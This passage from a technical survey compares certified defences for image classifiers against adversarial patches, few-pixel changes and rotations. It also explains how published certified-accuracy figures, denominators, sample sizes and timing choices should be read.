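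Metzen and Yatsura introduced a more flexible method, BagCert, in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021). BagCert combines small receptive fields with training that takes the certificate into account. On CIFAR-10, one version with receptive fields 7 pixels wide was close to the best setting for every patch size they tested and certified a useful share of images even against 10 × 10 patches. Sharma and colleagues report that certifying all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds.

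In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison, BagCert certified 59.95% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 × 5 patches, slightly more than the original column-voting method. It was also much less sensitive to patch shape, with certified accuracy ranging from 43.1% to 60.2% against 24-pixel rectangles.

### PatchCleanser

Column voting hides seven eighths of a CIFAR-10 image from the base network in each copy. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides only a small square, so almost any good classifier can serve as the base network.

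The method needs enough masks that every possible patch lies completely inside at least one of them. Saha, Yu and colleagues call this the covering property in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). For a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image, 25 masks of 10 × 10 pixels are enough. Their left edges can be at columns 0, 6, 12, 18 and 22, and their top edges at the same row numbers.

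One of the 25 masked copies is certain to hide the patch completely, but the classifier does not know which one. The other 24 may still contain some or all of the patch, so the attacker may control their labels and win a simple majority vote. PatchCleanser solves this problem with another round of masking:

1. It classifies every copy with one mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
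2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no such copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The developer certifies a clean image by checking that the base network labels it correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. With 25 masks, this means classifying 25 copies with one mask and 300 with two different masks.

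To see why this proves robustness, suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image whose correct label is "cat". One mask hides the patch completely. The copy with that mask is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the network labels it "cat". If all the one-mask copies agree, the result must therefore be "cat".

Suppose the patch makes the network label another copy "dog". The second round adds each mask in turn to this copy, including the one that hides the patch. With that mask added, the copy is identical to a clean image with two masks, which the network labels "cat". The label has changed, so PatchCleanser rejects "dog".

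The copy that hides the patch cannot fail this way, because adding any second mask gives the clean image with two masks, which is still labelled "cat". If "cat" was a minority label, PatchCleanser finds it in the second round. If "cat" was the majority label, every wrong minority label fails the second round and PatchCleanser returns "cat" in step 3.

The next table shows results that Lyu and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

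| Defence | Patch of 0.4% (2 × 2) | Patch of 2.4% (5 × 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Column voting | 83.9% / 68.9% | 83.9% / 56.2% |
| PatchGuard with small receptive fields | 84.5% / 63.8% | 83.9% / 47.3% |
| PatchGuard with column voting | 84.7% / 69.2% | 84.6% / 57.7% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 98.0% / 88.5% | 97.8% / 78.8% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 99.0% / 94.3% | 98.7% / 89.1% |

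PatchCleanser has by far the highest certified accuracy and barely reduces clean accuracy. The same transformer without a defence classified 99.0% of the images correctly. Part of PatchCleanser's advantage comes from its stronger base networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet and used CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels.

The network must also recognise an object when two parts of it are missing. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena and Verma, 2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified less than 5% of traffic signs with ordinary classifiers, because one mask could hide the symbol that identifies the sign.

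### Can one round of masks be enough?

The number of mask pairs grows with the square of the number of masks. Lyu and colleagues tried to avoid this with CertMask, which uses a single round of masking but covers every possible patch with several masks, usually six. If all the masked copies get the same label, CertMask returns that label. If not, but one class has exactly six votes, it returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy of 96.4% on CIFAR-10 for patches covering 2.4% of the image, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser.

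CertMask's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but they do not prove that the voting rule withstands an attacker. Suppose there are 30 masks and six of them hide the patch, so six copies vote "cat". The attacker may control the other 24. If 23 of them vote "dog" and one votes "cat", then "cat" has seven votes instead of exactly six, and CertMask returns the majority label, "dog". Agreement among all the copies of the clean image does not prevent this, because it does not restrict the votes of copies that contain the patch.

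Such agreement can prove that an attack will be noticed. If all the masked copies of the clean image have the correct label, at least one copy of an attacked image will have it too. A patch that makes the network misclassify the whole image must therefore cause a disagreement. Identifying the correct label requires a further argument, such as PatchCleanser's second round. CertMask's percentages should not be read as certified accuracy without a proof of this kind.

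### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser computes its certificate from the clean image. This is suitable for measuring robustness on a test set, but a deployed classifier may receive an image that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that existing masking defences cannot certify such an image if the patch has fooled the base network. The network gives the wrong label for the whole image and the correct one for the copy that hides the patch, so the labels disagree and the check fails. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label, but without a certificate.

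A voting classifier can certify the image it receives if the winning class leads by enough votes that every image differing by one patch, including the clean original, gets the same answer. For this to work after an attack, the lead on the clean image must be very large. On CIFAR-10, with bands of width 4 and a 5 × 5 patch, an attack can reduce the lead by 16 votes, and the remaining lead must be at least 16. Only a unanimous vote on the clean image guarantees this, and only if the tie rule is favourable.

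MRCert uses up to four masks at a time. It first checks whether all copies of the image with up to two masks get the same label as the unmasked image. If they do, it returns that label, and certifies it if all the copies with three masks match too. If any of these labels differ in the first check, MRCert looks for a mask that may have removed a patch, which it identifies by checking that the label stays the same when it adds any two more masks. It returns the label with this mask, and certifies it if adding any three more masks also leaves it unchanged.

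If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, MRCert can certify both the image and any version of it with one patch. Zhou and colleagues define round-trip certified accuracy as the share of test images that meet this condition and are classified correctly.

They compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, and with a voting method called VOT. All three used CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, so patches 16 and 32 pixels wide correspond to widths of about 2.3 and 4.6 pixels in the original images.

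| Patch width | Method | Clean | Certified | Round-trip certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 98.1% | 86.2% | 63.3% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 98.5% | 90.0% | impossible |
| 16 pixels | VOT | 89.3% | 76.9% | 56.9% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 97.6% | 67.4% | 28.2% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 98.2% | 80.9% | impossible |
| 32 pixels | VOT | 89.3% | 68.6% | 28.6% |

PatchCURE is the better choice for users who only need the correct answer after an attack, since it certifies more images at both sizes. MRCert's advantage is that it can certify patched images. At the larger size, VOT does this equally well but has lower clean accuracy.

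Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images. Among those on which the patch fooled the base network, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 41.5% at the smaller patch size and 46.6% at the larger one. PatchCURE certified none. The two percentages cover different sets of images, so they don't show that larger patches are easier to handle. The small patch fooled the network on only about a third of the images, probably the more vulnerable ones, while the large patch fooled it on almost all of them.

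These certificates assume that every image is either clean or contains a single patch of limited size. Like any robustness certificate, they do not guarantee that the label is correct.

### Running costs and the scope of the proof

These methods vary widely in how many times they run the base network for each image. Column voting needs 32 runs on CIFAR-10, feature partition aggregation needs one run for each of its small networks, and randomised ablation needs thousands of runs to estimate the vote reliably. The votes that determine the answer also give a certificate with almost no extra computation, even for a new image.

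With 25 masks, PatchCleanser needs only 25 classifier runs to label an image if all the one-mask copies get the same label, but certifying the image requires running all 325 copies with one or two masks. Allowing up to four masks, as MRCert does, increases the number of combinations to 15,275. Zhou and colleagues took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

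These proofs apply only to the complete classifier. If a developer certifies a network with PatchCleanser and then deploys it without the masking step to save time, a patch may fool the network as easily as before.

The guarantee also holds only for the threat model assumed in the count. Levine and Feizi tested their column-voting classifier on CIFAR-10 against an L-infinity attack, which can change every band at once. Under this attack, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

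## Smoothed classifiers for rotation

A voting classifier can also defend against rotation if it votes over copies of the image rotated by many random angles. An attacker who rotates the image first only shifts the range of angles the copies cover, so most votes should stay the same.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, found that voting over random rotations helps even without a certificate. Their attack tried 100 random rotations of up to 30° for each image and kept the most damaging one. On the attacked images, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 26% accurate, and a vote over 1,000 random angles raised this to 85%. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 73% to 99%. Both classifiers received the same attacked images, so an attacker who targeted the vote might do more damage.

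### The certificate if rotations added up exactly

Suppose rotating an image by a and then by b gives exactly the same image as rotating it once by a + b. Let the random angles follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let class A receive a share p of the votes. If the attacker has rotated the image by γ, the total angles of the copies centre on γ instead of 0.

The worst case for the classifier is a base network that answers A at every total angle below some threshold and B at every angle above it. For A to receive a share p of the votes on the clean image, the threshold must be at σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The vote becomes a tie when γ reaches the threshold, so A wins for every rotation smaller than

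σΦ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 30° and the top class gets 90% of the votes, the prediction is certified for rotations of up to 1.28 × 30° = 38.4° in either direction. If the runner-up's share is at most q, the limit becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger when several classes split the remaining votes.

The calculation is simpler for angles drawn uniformly between −w and w. A rotation by γ moves this window by γ, which replaces a share γ/(2w) of the votes. Class A keeps its majority if

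γ < 2w(p − 1/2).

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) compares the normal and uniform distributions at equal standard deviation. For σ = 30°, the matching uniform window has w = 52°. With 90% of the votes, the uniform distribution certifies 41.6°, slightly more than the normal. With 99%, it certifies only 51°, compared with 70° for the normal, and it can't certify more than w even with a unanimous vote.

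### Why rotations do not add up on a pixel grid

If a 5 × 5 image is black except for one white pixel immediately to the right of the centre, a 90° rotation moves that pixel directly above the centre without loss, because every source point falls exactly on a pixel. A 45° rotation needs interpolation, which spreads the white over three pixels with values of 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. A second 45° rotation then averages these interpolated values again.

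| Pixel | One rotation by 90° | Two rotations by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Directly above the centre | 1 | 0.38 |
| Two places above the centre | 0 | 0.20 |
| Diagonally above the centre, on each side | 0 | 0.12 |
| Left and right of the centre | 0 | 0.04 |

The L2 distance between the two results is 0.68. Rotating an image back has the same problem, so an attacked image does not return to the original even when the classifier draws the opposite angle.

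Rotating a square image by 45° also pushes its corners out of the frame, and no later rotation can restore them. Both research teams therefore black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This solves the corner problem but does not remove the interpolation error.

The error is large enough to invalidate the simple certificate. Fischer and colleagues computed the limit from the formula for 30 CIFAR-10 images and then tried random rotations within it. For 14 of the images, they found a rotation that changed the answer. With the corners blacked out and the networks retrained, this fell to 10. They found no changed answers when they replaced each double rotation with a single rotation by the total angle. On MNIST they found none in any version of the test.

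The difficulty arises because rotating an image requires interpolation on the pixel grid. *TPC* (2022) applies smoothing to point clouds, which are lists of positions in three-dimensional space. Rotating these points needs no interpolation, so two rotations always combine into another rotation. However, angles about different axes do not simply add, so the formula for a single angle does not apply directly.

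### Bounding the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues solve the problem by making the base network ignore the interpolation error. They define this error as the difference between the image rotated twice, by γ and then β, and the image rotated once by γ + β. Their method has three steps:

1. Find a number E that the L2 norm of the error almost never exceeds.
2. Replace the base network with an inner vote that provably gives the same answer to any two images within L2 distance E of each other, when one of them has a large enough certificate.
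3. Take the outer vote over random angles and apply the formula for rotations that add up exactly.

The inner vote classifies thousands of versions of a rotated copy, each with random Gaussian noise added to every pixel. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation s and a class receives a share p of the votes, no change with an L2 norm below sΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. This is the same formula as for angles, but it needs no correction here because pixel changes add up exactly. On MNIST, Fischer and colleagues used s = 0.25 and E = 0.45, so the winning class needs about 96.4% of the inner votes.

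To find E, they sampled images and random angles β and used interval arithmetic to bound the error over every γ the attacker could choose. They then tested the chosen E on 1,000 images with 8,000 angles. For at least 99% of images, the error exceeded E for at most 0.1% of the random angles. The certificate subtracts that 0.1% from the winner's share of the outer vote. Blurring each copy before classification reduces the error, because interpolation mainly affects fine detail.

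Calculating a separate E for each test image gives better results, since most images have a smaller error than the shared bound. The average fell to 0.34 on both datasets. However, this calculation requires the original image, so it can only measure robustness on a test set.

#### Certifying an image after the attack

A deployed classifier may receive an image that an attacker has already rotated. For L-infinity perturbations, a certificate around the received image also covers the original if the certified ball is large enough. This doesn't work for rotation, because rotating the received image back does not recover the original.

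Fischer and colleagues therefore compute an interval for each pixel of the unknown original, using every angle the attacker might have chosen. They then bound the interpolation error over all the originals that fit these intervals. On MNIST images rotated by attacks of up to 10°, the classifier was correct on 82%. For 81%, it also certified that the original would receive the same label. On ImageNet the intervals were far too wide. They gave an error bound E of about 40, and the method can handle at most about 2.

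### Transformation-specific smoothing

TSS avoids double rotations altogether. Its classifier votes only over copies with noisy pixels, without rotating them at random. The verifier chooses the angles in a regular pattern, and the L2 certificate covers the angles in between:

1. Divide the attacker's range into N angles and rotate the original image by each one.
2. Compute a number M such that every rotated image in the range lies within L2 distance M of one of these N images.
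3. Run the noisy vote on each of the N images and compute its L2 certificate. If every certificate has a radius greater than M and every vote has the same winner, the classifier is robust over the whole range.

For step 2, TSS places n finer angles between each pair of neighbouring angles and measures the distance from the image rotated to each one to the images at the two neighbours. A Lipschitz constant for the squared distance then bounds the distance at the angles in between. DeepG uses the same argument, but applies it to each pixel rather than to the whole image.

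The two levels of sampling save much computation because the finer images never go through the network. With N = 556 and n = 200 on CIFAR-10, TSS computes distances at more than 110,000 angles but runs the vote at only 556. The distance calculation takes less than two seconds with ten parallel processes, and its result applies to any network.

The vote uses up to 10,000 noisy copies at each angle. TSS draws them in batches, moves to the next angle as soon as the certified radius exceeds M, and stops without certifying the image if any angle fails. It also divides the permitted error probability among the N angles so the final certificate has the stated confidence.

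TSS needs much less pixel noise than the method of Fischer and colleagues. Their noise must be large enough to cover the error from interpolating twice, which finer sampling cannot reduce. In TSS, M shrinks as the angles get closer together. On CIFAR-10, TSS uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.18 to 0.3 in the earlier method, so the base network receives a clearer image.

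### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table gives the smoothed classifiers' results. For Fischer and colleagues, it uses the figures they corrected after fixing a bug, which differ from those in their conference paper. Their "runs" column is the number of random angles times the number of noisy copies per angle. Their certificates hold with 99% confidence, and those of Li and colleagues with 99.9%.

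| Method | Dataset and range | Clean | Certified | Runs of the base network | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error bound | MNIST, ±30° | 89% | 85% | 200 × 10,000 | 22 |
| Shared error bound | CIFAR-10, ±30° | 32% | 25% | 200 × 15,000 | 351 |
| Error bound per image | MNIST, ±50° | 93% | 82% | 200 × 10,000 | 74 |
| Error bound per image | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 43% | 37% | 50 × 15,000 | 144 |
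| Error bound per image | CIFAR-10, ±30° | 35% | 22% | 50 × 15,000 | 174 |
| TSS | MNIST, ±50° | 99.4% | 97.4% | up to 10,000 per angle | 20 |
| TSS | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 83.2% | 70.6% | up to 10,000 per angle | 53 |
| TSS | CIFAR-10, ±30° | 82.6% | 63.6% | up to 10,000 per angle | 141 |

TSS did much better on CIFAR-10, where the earlier method lost most of its accuracy even without an attack. Lower noise is probably the main reason, although the two teams also trained their base networks differently. When Li and colleagues attacked the TSS classifiers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 76.4% for rotations of up to 10° and 69.2% for up to 30°. Tighter certificates could therefore raise certified accuracy by at most about six percentage points in either case.

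The number of random angles limits what the earlier method can certify. At σ = 30° and with 50 angles, it can certify 30° only if at most one vote goes against the winning class, because a sample that small has a wide margin of error. With 200 angles, about 9% of the votes can go against the winning class. With the shared bound, using 200 angles instead of 50 raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 19% to 25%, but took four times as long.

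### Later smoothing methods

Much of the later work extends smoothing to other transformations. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) considers scaling, which also needs interpolation. It reports that the average interpolation error on CIFAR-10 images is too large to offset with Gaussian noise without losing too much accuracy. *GSmooth* (2022) covers more complex changes such as rotational blur.

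*General Lipschitz* (2023) improves certificates for transformations that TSS calls "resolvable", meaning that two in a row can always be replaced by a single one of the same kind. For brightness changes combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels, its method certified 46% of images, compared with 2% for TSS. Rotation with interpolation is not resolvable.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a fixed list of transformations. Its method finds the 500 training images nearest to the input and adds noise mainly in the directions in which those images differ. The certificate covers an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) around the input. The ellipsoid can include natural variations that nobody has described with a formula, but the certificate doesn't guarantee robustness over any stated range of angles. The proof also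 assumes that the noise distribution stays the one computed for the original image, so a classifier that recomputed the neighbours from an attacked image would need a further argument.

### Is a probabilistic certificate good enough?

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* argues that smoothing may be inadequate for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving, because it can certify an image that is not robust. The paper's deterministic verifier avoids this risk. The network it certifies needs only one run per prediction, while a smoothed classifier may need up to 10,000.

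Researchers who use smoothing can reply that they choose the error probability in advance. Li and colleagues' *SoK* survey defines a probabilistic verifier as one that rejects any non-robust input with at least a set probability, such as 99.9%. The randomness comes from the verifier's samples, so an attacker can't make errors more likely by choosing an unusual image. At 99.9% confidence, a test on 500 images would produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average.

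When the vote is clear, greater confidence also reduces the certified radius only slightly. If all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the certified L2 radius by about 6%.

However, taking more samples does not change what the certificate covers. *Position* (2025) explains that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so an existing network used without a vote still needs direct verification.

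The strongest argument for smoothing is that it works with large networks, because it doesn't need bounds on their neurons. According to the *SoK* survey, complete verifiers scale to CIFAR-10, while smoothing scales to ImageNet. TSS certified 30.4% of 500 ImageNet photographs against rotations of up to 30°, taking about 39 minutes per image. Fischer and colleagues had already reported ImageNet results, but they estimated the interpolation error by sampling the attacker's angles, so those results cover only random attacks.

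On ImageNet, TSS had much lower clean accuracy than an undefended network, at 46.2% compared with 74.4%. Under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the two had almost the same accuracy, at 37.8% for TSS and 37.0% for the undefended network. Halving the amount of noise raised TSS's clean accuracy to 55.6% but reduced its certified accuracy to 9.8%, while doubling it lowered both, to 32.2% and 20.0%.

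## What the reported percentages count, and which can be compared

Each certificate covers one image, so a published percentage is the number of certified images divided by some total. Researchers choose the attack, the images, the total and the time allowed, and these choices vary so much between studies that two similar percentages may measure very different things.

### How researchers report each attack

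For patches, the usual figure is certified accuracy at a stated patch size, with the patch free to appear anywhere.

For few-pixel changes, researchers who verify an existing network usually fix t, the number of pixels an attacker may change, and count the images they verify. Those who build voting classifiers often report the median number of changed pixels for which an image is certified. This median does not show how certified accuracy changes with t. If it is 12 pixels, the classifier could be certified at t = 3 on 60% of the images or on 95%.

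For rotation, researchers report certified accuracy over a range of angles, along with the time per image and the width of the pieces into which the verifier splits that range. The width affects the amount of computation, but a certificate for ±10° covers the same angles whether the verifier used 20 pieces or 100,000, because every piece has to pass.

The table gives a representative result for each approach. FPA stands for feature partition aggregation.

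| Method | Classifier | Dataset | Perturbation set | Test images | Result | Denominator | Guarantee | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | one network, trained on its bounds | CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 patch, any position | test set | 30.3% | all images | certain | not reported |
| BagCert | network with small receptive fields | CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 patch, any position | 10,000 | 60.0% | all images | certain | 0.004 |
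| FocusBranch | convolutional network | MNIST | any 5 pixels | 100 | 100% | 67 images with no known attack | certain | 49.4 |
| FocusBranch | convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | any 3 pixels, all colours | 10 | 80% | 5 images with no known attack | certain | 302 |
| FPA | vote of small networks | CIFAR-10 | any 13 pixels | test set | at least 50% | all images | certain | 0.007 |
| Super-DeepG | network trained on rotated images and PGD | CIFAR-10 | ±10°, pieces of 1° | 100 | 65% | all images | certain | 1.90 |
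| FGV | network trained for FGV | CIFAR-10 | ±10°, pieces of 0.0002° | 10,000 | 63.2% | all images | certain | 1.04 |
| TSS | vote over noisy copies | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 500 | 70.6% | all images | 99.9% confidence | 53 |

### Three denominators for one result

The 100% reported for FocusBranch means that it verified all 67 of the MNIST images it was left to check. The test started with 100 images, of which the network classified 94 correctly, and Deng and colleagues excluded 27 of those because they knew of attacks on them that change at most five pixels. The 67 verified images are 71.3% of the correctly classified images and 67% of all 100, and only the 67% is certified accuracy.

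The same calculation for each t shows how much the choice matters.

| t | Verified | Share of candidates | Share of correctly classified images | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 of 84 candidates | 100% | 89.4% | 84% |
| 4 | 74 of 74 | 100% | 78.7% | 74% |
| 5 | 67 of 67 | 100% | 71.3% | 67% |
| 6 | 55 of 62 | 88.7% | 58.5% | 55% |

From three pixels to five, the share of candidates stays at 100% while certified accuracy falls by 17 points. As t grows, attacks succeed on more images, and those images are excluded from the denominator. A better attack can therefore raise the share without any new proof. If someone found attacks on five of the seven unverified images at t = 6, the share would rise from 88.7% to 96.5%. The share of candidates is still useful for comparing verifiers on the same network, because it leaves out images that no sound verifier could certify.

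Studies of rotation often report certified images as a percentage of the correctly classified images, not of all the images tested. On MNIST this changes little, since ordinary networks classify almost every image correctly. On CIFAR-10 the difference can be large. For rotations of up to 10°, DeepG certified 65 of 100 images, 74 of which were classified correctly. The DeepG paper reports this result as 87.8% (65 of 74), while Cohen and colleagues report it as 65% (65 of 100).

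In VNN-COMP, the annual verification contest, neither the share of cases solved nor the score is a certified accuracy. Some benchmarks leave out easy cases. One CIFAR-10 benchmark, for example, excludes images on which PGD found an attack and images that a method like CROWN could easily verify. Ladner and colleagues also scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

### Ten, a hundred or ten thousand images

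A test on a small sample gives only a rough estimate of certified accuracy on all the images a network might receive. If the test images are a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals for three of the results are:

| Result | Test images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FocusBranch on CIFAR-10, t = 3: 40% of all images | 10 | 17% to 69% |
| FocusBranch on MNIST, t = 5: 67% of all images | 100 | 57% to 75% |
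| FGV on CIFAR-10, ±10°: 63.2% | 10,000 | 62.3% to 64.1% |

The ten-image result shows that the method can work on CIFAR-10, but ten images are too few for a reliable estimate of the network's robustness. Even between two separate samples of 100 images, a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. On the network in the last row, FGV certified 65% of the first 100 CIFAR-10 images and 63.2% of the full test set.

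Comparisons are more reliable when both methods are tested on the same network and images. If one verifier then certifies five more images than another, the difference cannot be due to one of them being given easier images, although it might be larger or smaller on other images.

### Small print in the threat model

Chiang and colleagues count individual colour values in their few-pixel certificates, while randomised ablation counts whole pixels. Chiang and colleagues write their bound as a sum of the k largest weights of individual inputs, so on CIFAR-10, k = 10 covers changes to ten colour values. That is enough for any three whole pixels, but not four. Randomised ablation's certificate for ten pixels covers changes to all 30 of their colour values. Results listed at "10" for both methods are therefore not directly comparable, because the randomised ablation result is for a stronger attack.

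The same difference affected the attacks on FocusBranch's networks. Deng and colleagues searched for adversarial images with σ-zero, an attack designed to change as few input values as possible. On colour images σ-zero counts individual colour values rather than whole pixels, so they did not use it on CIFAR-10 and took the known attacks from earlier work.

Rotating a square image leaves parts of the frame with no source pixels, about 7% of the area at 10° and 15% at 30°. Cohen and colleagues' interpolation formula pads these parts with black. The smoothing methods also black out the corners of unrotated images, about 21% of the area. This hardly matters on MNIST, where the border is already black, but on CIFAR-10 it means that TSS and Super-DeepG certify different sets of images even for the same range of angles.

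Robust accuracy can be far higher against a patch at one fixed position than against a patch the attacker can place anywhere. Suppose a classifier withstands a 5 × 5 patch on 99% of CIFAR-10 images at each of the 784 possible positions. If the same 1% of images fail at every position, robust accuracy against a patch placed anywhere is also 99%. If different images fail at different positions, it could be as low as zero. The group-lasso verifier's results cover only fixed positions, so they can't be compared with results for a patch that can be placed anywhere.

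### Time limits and average times

Given enough time, a complete verifier would decide every image, so its published score depends on how long the researchers let it run. On the ten CIFAR-10 images, the score was four with a 30-minute limit and five in an earlier study with a five-hour limit.

Deng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison also uses results from different computers. Their computer could not run CoVerD with the top-t rule in the required configuration, so they used that method's published results and counted every proof that had taken more than 30 minutes as a failure. By that count, CoVerD verified three images and FocusBranch verified four. Because the hardware differed, the one-image gap is weak evidence that FocusBranch is better.

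Average times can also mislead, because Deng and colleagues average only over the images each tool verified. On one fully connected MNIST network, the average for CoVerD with the top-t rule fell from 109.2 seconds at t = 4 to 33.1 seconds at t = 6, even though the problem had not become easier. CoVerD verified 78 images at t = 4 but only 19 at t = 6, probably the easiest ones. FocusBranch had a higher average at t = 6, 53.5 seconds, but it verified 49 images within the same limit.

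On a Fashion-MNIST network, FocusBranch verified four of 47 candidates at t = 6, taking ten minutes on average for those four. If the other 43 all ran until the time limit, the average over all 47 was about 28 minutes. An average over only the verified candidates therefore leaves out most of the running time. A graph of how many images each tool verifies within a given time avoids this problem.

### Attacks as upper bounds

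Attacks such as σ-zero give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. The next table shows both bounds for the eleven networks that Deng and colleagues tested at every t, with 100 images per network.

| t | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under known attacks | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0 points |
| 4 | 76.3% | 77.2% | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 58.3% | 67.3% | 9.0 points |
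| 6 | 33.4% | 58.7% | 25.4 points |

At t = 3 the two figures are equal, so robust accuracy on these images is exactly 85.5%. FocusBranch proved that every image the attacks failed to break is robust, so the attacks missed no vulnerable images.

At t = 6, a quarter of the images are unresolved, and this alone doesn't show whether a better verifier would certify them or a better attack would break them. Accuracy under attack falls by eight to ten points with each extra pixel, but certified accuracy drops by 25 points between t = 5 and t = 6, so most of that drop probably comes from the verifier running out of time, not from the networks becoming much less robust.

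Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound loose. Digital watermarking, one of the two defences that Chiang and colleagues broke, had an accuracy of 59.3% on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack with 5 × 5 patches, but only 45.3% on clean images. Chiang and colleagues explain that the defence always removes part of the image, which helps when a patch is there and otherwise destroys useful detail. The attack was plainly too weak, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so robust accuracy could not have been above 45.3%.

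### Why a median of 12 pixels does not beat a proof for five

Much of voting's apparent wide lead in the published L0 results comes from differences in how robust the classifiers are, because the figures describe different classifiers. Hammoudeh and Lowd report median certificates on MNIST of 12 pixels for FPA and 10 for the improved version of randomised ablation, while complete verifiers work at three to six pixels.

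Deng and colleagues' counts can be converted to medians. Of the nine MNIST networks they tested at every t, seven have a median certificate of five pixels, one has four, and one has at least six. One of the networks with a median of five classified all 100 images correctly, but attacks that change at most six pixels succeed on 54 of them, so no sound verifier, however fast, could raise its median above five.

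The other eight networks leave some room for improvement, since each has between 59 and 68 images with no known attack at t = 6. Across all nine networks, known attacks break about nine more images per hundred for each extra pixel. If that rate continued, they would break half of the images at seven or eight pixels. Levine and Feizi's attack on an ordinary MNIST network supports this estimate, as it needed a median of only nine pixels. Networks like these therefore probably can't reach a median of 12, whichever verifier is used.

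Voting classifiers are harder to attack with a few pixels, but FPA sacrifices clean accuracy, which is 87.2%, to reach its median of 12. Their certificates can also be loose, since attacks on randomised ablation had to change far more pixels than its certificates cover.

A classifier can also be robust to changes in many pixels without using a vote. Chiang and colleagues compared randomised ablation with single networks they trained on interval bounds. The table gives certified accuracies at equal t.

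| t | MNIST, interval training | MNIST, randomised ablation | CIFAR-10, interval training | CIFAR-10, randomised ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 90.3% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 79.1% | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 86.8% | 29.2% | 25.6% | 45.0% |

On MNIST, the interval-trained network for t = 10 certifies far more than half of the images, so its median certificate is at least ten pixels, which is larger than the ablation classifier's. It does this with one of the loosest verifiers, which suggests that training matters more here than the precision of the proof. On CIFAR-10 the ablation classifier does better, and its true lead is larger than the table suggests because the interval bound counts colour values rather than whole pixels. The comparison also favours interval training because Chiang and colleagues trained a new network for each t but used a single ablation classifier,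 with the setting that gave the largest median.

#### What experiment would rank them

To compare methods of proof, researchers would have to apply them to the same classifier. FPA would suit this test because its answer is a fixed function of the image. Its voting certificate is calculated as if changing one pixel can flip the vote of the network that receives it. A complete verifier could check whether that is true for each network, and might certify more pixels on the same images. The voting certificate can't be applied to an ordinary network, because there are no votes to count.

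Cohen and colleagues compared the speed of Super-DeepG and FGV at certifying rotations. They ran both methods on the networks trained for FGV, with the same 10,000 images and the same graphics processor, and chose Super-DeepG's pieces so that both methods certified almost the same share of images. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG certified 63.1% in 0.97 seconds per image and FGV 63.2% in 1.04 seconds. On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified 94.3% in 0.17 seconds per image and FGV 94.2% in 0.0020 seconds. FGV is about 85 times faster on its own MNIST network but has no real speed advantage on CIFAR-10. The percentages are nearly equal by design, so they do not show that the methods are equally precise.

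To choose a complete system, a user needs a different experiment, one that trains an ordinary network, an interval-trained network and a voting classifier to similar clean accuracy and tests them on the same few thousand images. It would report certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at every t from 1 to about 15, along with the time per prediction and per certificate.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic

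Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the result can depend on the precision and on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic it gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, attacked verifiers by exploiting differences in how computers do arithmetic. They gave an MNIST network a few extra neurons that detect how the arithmetic is being done and, under certain conditions, change the network's answers. One of the resulting networks was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it received images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received them in batches of ten.

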